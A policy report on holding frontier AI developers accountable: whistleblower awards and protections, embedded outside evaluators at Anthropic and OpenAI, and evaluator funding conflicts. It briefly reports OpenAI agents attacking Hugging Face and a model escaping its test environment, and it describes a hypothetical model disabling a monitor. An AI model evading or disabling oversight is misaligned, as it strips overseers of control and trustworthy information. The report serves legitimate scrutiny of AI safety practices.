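By the end of the 2023 fiscal year, the SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people (SEC, *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*). Awards then fell from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*). A few large cases can distort these totals, and a single award of nearly $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 figure. The SEC's 2025 report counts 48 recipients, an average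 of about $1.25 million each. Although the SEC awarded $60 million in 2025, it paid out $171 million that year, mostly for awards made in earlier years, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. Whistleblowers may therefore wait a long time for an amount they can't predict.

People outside a company can also qualify for SEC whistleblower awards by providing "independent analysis", which includes analysis of public material that reveals something not apparent from the material itself. In 2016 the SEC awarded more than $700,000 to an outsider whose detailed analysis led to a successful case. An AI researcher might qualify by showing that a developer's claims to investors about its safeguards were false.

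Hiding safety information isn't in itself a securities violation. For a whistleblower to earn an SEC award, the developer must have misled investors about something that mattered to them, and the sanctions must be large enough. In 2024, two investment advisers settled SEC charges over false claims about their use of AI. They paid $400,000 between them, which was too little for any tip to have earned an award.

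Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) suggests another possibility, the False Claims Act. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and normally keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. It could apply if a developer lied about a model's safety to win a federal contract, but not if it lied only to the public.

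### Why financial auditors usually can't collect

Congress barred the SEC from paying a whistleblower award to someone who discovers a violation during a legally required audit of a company's financial statements, if reporting it to the SEC would conflict with the auditor's duties under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. Section 10A requires auditors who find a likely illegal act to tell the company's management and make sure its audit committee knows. If the act is serious and the company doesn't deal with it, the auditor must report to the board. If the board doesn't notify the SEC within one business day, the auditor must send the SEC its report to the board.

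An award would pay auditors for something the law already requires them to do, and could tempt an employee of the audit firm to contact the SEC before the firm had finished the required steps. For similar reasons, SEC rules generally exclude a company's internal auditors and people whose firm the company hired to investigate possible violations. They may still qualify in some cases, such as when 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally. In 2014 the SEC awarded more than $300,000 to an employee with audit or compliance duties who had waited that long while the company did nothing.

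Suppose an AI auditor finds that a developer has hidden failed safety tests from its investors. The ban on awards for financial audits wouldn't apply, because the auditor wasn't checking financial statements. But the auditor would probably be excluded from an award if the developer had hired the auditor's firm to investigate a possible violation of law. In either case, the auditor could report to the SEC, because SEC rules forbid anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation.

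If the developer had misled only the public, the auditor could not claim an award, no equivalent of section 10A would require them to report the concealment, and their contract might forbid them to. Copying only the SEC's exclusion into an AI law would not solve this. The law should also require auditors to report serious concealment to the developer's board and then to a regulator, and should override any contract that prevents this.

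Awards for routine audit findings would probably do more harm than good. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 10% to 30% share would be worth $100,000 to $300,000. The upper figure equals the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the cost of a light audit, so an auditor could double its income from such an audit by finding a violation. Developers still control most of what auditors see, and a developer that knew about this incentive would show its auditor as little as possible. The auditor might also be tempted to let a small problem grow before reporting it. An award makes more sense for an audit firm's employee who reports that the firm hid a finding to keep a client.

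### What AI law offers insiders

AI-specific laws have so far protected whistleblowers from retaliation but have not paid them for information. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing employees who report a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. Employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

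An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A successful employee can recover attorney's fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer but doesn't reward the employee for the information.

The protection covers only staff who deal with critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report a violation of law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that it's unclear whether current law would protect an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might escape its test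 environment and had warned the government before the attack on Hugging Face.

#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the developer hasn't broken a law. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. The labor-law blog OnLabor prefers the bill to SB 53 because it would protect more people and cover more kinds of disclosure.

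Congress hasn't passed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley also tried to fast-track the original bill in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill could still pass then because it has sponsors from both parties.

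The bill covers a developer's employees and independent contractors, but outside auditors may not qualify. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators who test models under contract. Many of these evaluators have no contract with the developer themselves because they work for a firm that does. European law is clearer, since the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act, including those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

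Under these laws, reports go mostly to managers and officials. That limits the spread of dangerous details, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard, but the public learns only what officials decide to release.

#### Would awards for AI insiders help?

The federal bill offers no awards, but some researchers have proposed paying AI whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting sanction, as the SEC does. They found that money played some part in 27% of the whistleblowing cases they studied, although awards were rarely available. At least 57% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. This suggests that awards would persuade some people to come forward, but many others would care more about keeping their jobs.

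The proposal's main weakness is that penalties under AI laws are small compared with what an insider can lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company backed down after press coverage. An award of 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would have replaced only about 15% of that equity, and only after the state won its case and collected the money. Legislators who want awards to influence well-paid employees would need much larger penalties, or a fund that pays a fixed sum for important evidence regardless of the penalty.

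## What do developers let outside evaluators see and publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI now let some outside evaluators work inside the company with some of the access that employees have. An embedded evaluator might be able to read the incident report that the nonprofit in the invented case wants, without suing anyone or waiting for an insider to hand it over. But only the developer can invite an evaluator in, and their contract determines how much the public learns.

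Anthropic gives METR roughly the access its own risk staff have and can't veto what METR publishes. OpenAI gives four organizations access to selected material, and at least two of them can interview only staff OpenAI has approved. Both companies can have confidential details removed from a report.

### Earlier reviews

Before these programs, evaluators mostly worked from what a developer chose to send them. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, and it commented on Anthropic's redactions.

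Marking those conclusions showed readers what they had to take on trust. Commenting on redactions is less useful, because a developer can also leave evidence out of its report. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later Anthropic report, METR noted that the company had relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey but published only summaries of them. Anthropic hadn't asked for comments on any specific redactions, and METR didn't assess whether the company should have released the underlying evidence. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

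For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. This lets a company remove facts that support METR's opinion, though it can't rewrite the opinion itself. xAI has also given METR model access and usage credits, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

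OpenAI allowed closer inspection in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator said the agents' results were often wrong or missing key details. More time on site would probably have helped the investigation more than access to more files.

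RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control Instead of Safety"), a summary of Reuters' reporting, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the investigators' report and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. But such changes are harder to notice than redactions because they leave no visible gap.

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system it uses to monitor its own agents. They worked there from July 21 to August 11, always with an escort and on devices that never left the building. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that it had done so. Readers did learn that the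 system had serious flaws and that the evaluators hadn't verified the company's repairs.

### Negotiating the right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On October 5, both companies were still privately asking for strict control over publication, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By October 8, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

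Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The anonymous account therefore has some support, at least for certain evaluators.

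The companies worried that evaluators would take their secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A leak is a realistic concern. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

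A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For instance, if a training method led a model to deceive its supervisors, an evaluator might have to describe the method to explain the problem. Removing that description would protect the developer's investment but make the finding hard to check.

In its own proposals, published on October 14, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said that outsiders should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include training code and the company's simulation tools. In a separate open letter, more than 200 scientists and researchers called for independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation by developers,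 according to RBC-Ukraine.

Private interviews are probably the hardest of these requests for a developer to accept, because the developer can inspect a document before handing it over but can't know in advance what an employee will say. For the same reason, interviews are especially useful to an evaluator who doesn't yet know which documents to request.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Six METR employees received desks, company hardware, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on these risks.

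The evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is cautious about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when there is a strong enough reason. The METR team also can't share its work with METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the chance of a leak, but it also prevents those colleagues from checking the team's analysis.

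METR can publish its assessment of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information. METR promised that its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

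These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The third tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

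A trial period makes sense for an organization that has never handled a developer's secrets, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company that will decide whether it moves up a tier. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing the conditions for moving up and letting someone outside the company decide whether an evaluator has met them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

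OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists a different task for each assessor:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. It also plans another test of the company's monitoring.
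- Transluce is looking for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether a model behaves as intended after the later stages of training.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models to explain their behavior. It is helping OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs, and will publish some of what it learns.

The first three are checking OpenAI's safety work, while Goodfire is mainly helping with it. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is weak evidence that outsiders are holding the company to account.

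Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It is sending six people for four months, or about 500 working days in total if all work full-time. The three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 working days on site between them. Apollo's team can examine selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI also provides the tools and computing power for Apollo's own experiments.

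METR has much less freedom at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It can choose what to investigate, but only within the largest training run, using a sample of the checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed more extensive access. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR may be unable to tell whether a problem there also affected earlier runs.

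| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators see | METR sees roughly what risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report. | Each assessor sees selected models and records for its own task. |
| Whom they may interview | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR. | Apollo and Transluce may interview staff whom OpenAI has approved. Assessors can ask to speak to others. |
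| Who can stop publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. It must approve first-tier reports. | OpenAI can seek redactions from Apollo, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. It can also decline to confirm what employees said. |
| How readers learn of the limits | METR describes its access and can publicly dispute redactions. | Apollo lists questions it couldn't assess, and can explain how redactions or a refusal to confirm a statement affect its conclusions. |

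Both companies rely on publicity to discourage unreasonable redactions. METR can complain that Anthropic has redacted too much, but it can't make the company restore the text. Apollo's summary of its disclosure terms names no arbitrator for such disputes. An independent reviewer could read a disputed passage in private, as judges do in public-records cases, and decide whether keeping it secret matters more than publishing the explanation that depends on it.

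Apollo's summary also contains no cooling-off rule, which would make evaluators wait before joining a developer they had assessed or one of its rivals. Such a rule could matter because an assessor that hoped for a large buyout offer from a developer would have a strong reason to be lenient. OpenAI, for example, considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire declined.

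### How an unfavorable finding would reach the public

One of the claims Apollo is testing is that OpenAI's models haven't tried to undermine the company during internal use. Suppose, as an invented example, that Apollo discovers an unreleased model disabled a monitor while helping OpenAI's engineers. Under Apollo's published terms, the finding would go through five stages:

1. **Finding the incident.** Apollo searches the monitoring records for signs that the model interfered with its supervision. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, so Apollo may never see the relevant record.
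2. **Asking staff about it.** Apollo can question engineers whom OpenAI has approved. If another engineer contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Someone who would speak only in confidence may therefore say nothing.
3. **Confirming what they said.** An approved engineer tells Apollo that managers had known about the incident for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
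4. **Reviewing the draft.** OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask for this merely because the conclusion is embarrassing.
5. **Publishing the report.** Apollo gives its methods, conclusions and limitations. It can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how this and any redactions weaken the report.

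The public would probably learn about the model's behavior, because Apollo could establish it from records. The managers' delay is much easier to hide. If the engineer's account is the only evidence, OpenAI can keep the delay out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Readers would learn that a refusal had limited Apollo's conclusions, but perhaps not that the refusal concerned what managers knew.

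Requiring confirmation gives a company a fair chance to correct employees, who can misremember events or repeat rumors. But OpenAI could correct errors by publishing a reply beside the employee's anonymous account. If the details really are confidential, Apollo should at least be able to name the subject on which OpenAI refused to comment.

### Does OpenAI's pilot meet its promise?

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Several AI safety researchers say the November agreements fall well short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

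OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list and use a formal process to get statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

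Ahmad may be right about the depth of the access, but Altman's promise was also about its breadth. An employee can ask a colleague an unplanned question or come across a worrying discussion, whereas the assessors have to know much more about what they are looking for. This may not matter for Apollo's study of training data, but it would matter in an investigation into whether managers had ignored a warning.

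Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a voluntary step with credible partners but concludes that they don't fulfill Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between developers and the Trump administration, instead of the pledge. On the published terms, he is right that OpenAI hasn't yet provided employee-like access. OpenAI has called the agreements a first phase, so it could still provide that access in a later phase.

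### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, while it was negotiating with assessors. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and that the company gave him no details and nothing in writing.

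Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They believed OpenAI had punished them for raising safety concerns or working closely with outsiders, and warned that the firings were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR.

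OpenAI gave a different explanation in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust more serious than the researchers' letter suggested, denied firing anyone for raising concerns, and said it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

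OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, so Korbak's fear of a complete withdrawal proved wrong. OpenAI hasn't specified what information the researchers mishandled or how, though a company can have good reasons to keep such details private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Korbak lost his job over a serious leak or ordinary cooperation with an evaluator.

This uncertainty could make the new assessments less informative. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong may tell assessors as little as possible, even with approval to meet them. OpenAI could reassure staff by publishing rules on what they may share and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. It could do this without discussing the three researchers.

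### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of whether an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion. From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees. On November 5, it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

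Anthropic had obvious reasons to dislike the finding, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei had recently called for the industry to slow down. METR published it anyway, which is better evidence of its freedom than a contract that hasn't yet led to an uncomfortable report. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work was separate from the embedded program, so it doesn't show how well the October terms work.

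Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speedup. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but he defended the redactions, saying the explanation for the speedup was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible safety argument as well as a commercial one, but it applies more strongly to Anthropic's methods than to the size of the speedup. Publishing a range for the speedup without the techniques behind it would help outsiders judge the risk and give competitors little to copy.

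## Who pays outside evaluators, and does it change what they report?

Developers run about two-thirds of the evaluations cited in system cards. A small group of donors, governments and developers pays for the rest. In other industries, reports have been more favorable when the company under review paid for them. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditors can make their reports far more honest. No published study has tested whether payment changes what AI evaluators report.

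### The evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is the best source on this funding. It covers 75 public system cards and traces every evaluation to the organization that ran it, then to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card. The same few evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

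The same foundations, companies and governments fund outside evaluators more often than chance would explain. This concentration makes outside testing fragile, because one donor's change of plan can affect several evaluators at once. It could also mislead readers, because agreement among three evaluators is less reassuring than it seems if one foundation pays all three.

The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so a confidential contract wouldn't appear on it. The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of hours or dollars, so a two-day test may count as much as a two-month one. The map also can't show whether evaluators soften their findings for the people who fund them. Researchers could study that by comparing paid and unpaid evaluations of the same model, and it would help if system cards listed who paid for each one.

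### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It gets support from foundations, individuals, pooled donor funds and the UK AI Security Institute, and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for joint work with the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR.

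In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, since donors often commit money for several years at once, but METR is clearly much richer than it was. It now has trouble spending the money. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers.

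METR does accept free access to models and a significant amount of free usage. A developer could withdraw the free usage from an evaluator it disliked, though it couldn't easily use it to buy a conclusion. In the invented case, model usage accounts for $30,000 of the $150,000 investigation. If the developer supplied that usage free, the nonprofit would depend on the developer for a fifth of the investigation's budget.

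METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Barnes once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. The change was sensible because the old limit would have let employees who owned shares in their company provide almost half of METR's budget.

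Philanthropic money can be unpredictable. Revenue at Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, mostly from savings. Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in a single year, so such figures exaggerate the swings, but few evaluators have enough savings to get through a year without grants.

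Redwood's finances recovered in November 2025 with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organization. In an interview, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that evaluators like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The interview also discusses an estimate that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American giving.

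Evaluators may receive only a small share of that, but even a small share would be large by their standards. However, the money depends on the success of the companies they evaluate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) argues that funding for independent scrutiny increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recalls an earlier case, in which nonprofits had counted on grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed. If investors lost confidence in AI companies after a serious accident, evaluators could lose their donors when the public most needed an investigation.

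### Evaluators that developers pay

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, so even a small part would exceed METR's usual budget.

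Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a harsh report could endanger both the evaluation contract and a wider commercial relationship. This resembles Arthur Andersen's dual role as Enron's auditor and consultant, except that Accenture is also Anthropic's customer. That gives it reasons to want a safe product, but also reasons not to announce that the product it has built its business around is unsafe.

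Anthropic acknowledges the problem. In its announcement, quoted by CNBC, it said, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources". It pays Accenture itself because the work is urgent and no such funding system exists yet. Nonprofit evaluators planned to use their own money to test parts of the embedded program. Until then, a developer could reduce suspicion by paying an evaluator several years in advance, with no right to cancel because of a finding.

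OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash, usage credits or both, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rule is necessary, but an assessor could still expect to lose the next contract after an unwelcome report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described an auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

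Those terms are the best guide to payment in OpenAI's November 2026 pilot. METR's policy requires it to do its assessment unpaid, but the other three assessors could accept payment. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI should also publish what it pays each assessor, because a contract worth 2% of an assessor's income creates much less pressure than one worth 60%.

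Venture capital is a third source of funding. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Investors' money can keep a young evaluator from depending on its first few clients, but investors eventually want revenue. Revenue from banks or hospitals deciding which model to buy gives the evaluator a reason to be accurate, while revenue from developers who want a flattering score brings back the conflict of interest.

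### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't lose a client when they report an unfavorable finding. Britain's AI Security Institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Governments can also pay others to do the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes evaluations that a government develops itself from those it develops with contractors or supports through grants.

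Public funding doesn't guarantee evaluators enough time or access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards, so the public had to rely on the company's word.

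Berger told Smith that government institutes also struggle to keep their staff. These institutes answer to politicians, who may want to attract AI companies or avoid embarrassing a favored one. A government that funds evaluators through a levy or multi-year grants has less influence over them than one that sets their budget every year.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still have a financial link to them through its donors. A donor may own part of a developer, and a damaging report could reduce the value of that stake. In September 2026, a widely shared post by the writer Kevin Bass alleged that an evaluator of Anthropic had a conflict of interest because of such a link. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the accusation without verifying it.

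The accusation concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Most of the money Coefficient Giving has distributed also came from the couple's fortune, and Bass claims that this money supports METR.

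Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Berger added that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate from the couple's foundation. METR states in its conflict policy that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it seeks a broad range of independent funders.

Moskovitz's answer addresses personal enrichment, but a foundation can also have a conflict of interest. If a report reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, a $7.7 billion stake would lose $77 million, about twice Redwood's grant. The foundation would have less to give away, including to evaluators. It might also welcome a harsh report about a rival developer. None of this shows that Moskovitz or Berger has tried to influence a report.

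Bass's case is weaker for METR than for Redwood, whose grant from Coefficient Giving is public. METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete, includes neither Coefficient Giving nor the couple's foundation. But it includes other donors with links to Anthropic, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt Sciences' co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in the same round. METR bans donations from employees of AI developers, but an outside investor may own far more of a company than any of its engineers.

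Evaluators can also own shares themselves. Epoch AI, which tracks and tests AI models, discloses in *Support us* that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks within a diversified portfolio. A broad index fund gives an evaluator little reason to favor one developer, but a portfolio weighted towards AI is harder to defend because the evaluator would lose money if its findings slowed the whole industry.

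Banning donations from everyone who owns AI shares would leave evaluators with few large donors, since the biggest technology companies make up much of the stock market. A better rule would require donors with more than, say, 1% of their wealth in one AI developer to disclose the holding and give through a fund whose managers choose the recipients. The evaluator would then have less reason to worry about offending a particular donor.

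Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are social rather than financial. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't meet the standards for financial auditors, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. METR's finding that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research is good evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism, though it doesn't rule out that METR has sometimes softened its wording because of them.

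### What happens when the client pays

Bond ratings offer a rare chance to isolate the effect of who pays. In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged the companies. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where Standard & Poor's had more to gain, such as those likely to bring large fees.

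This was not an experiment, and something else might have changed at Standard & Poor's in 1974. Higher ratings also aren't necessarily less accurate. The strongest causal evidence comes from a randomized trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

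Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The plant chose the auditor, negotiated the price and paid the bill, and the auditor sent its report to the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the existing system. In the other, for two years, the rules changed in several ways:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
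- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, without telling the auditors in advance which ones.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

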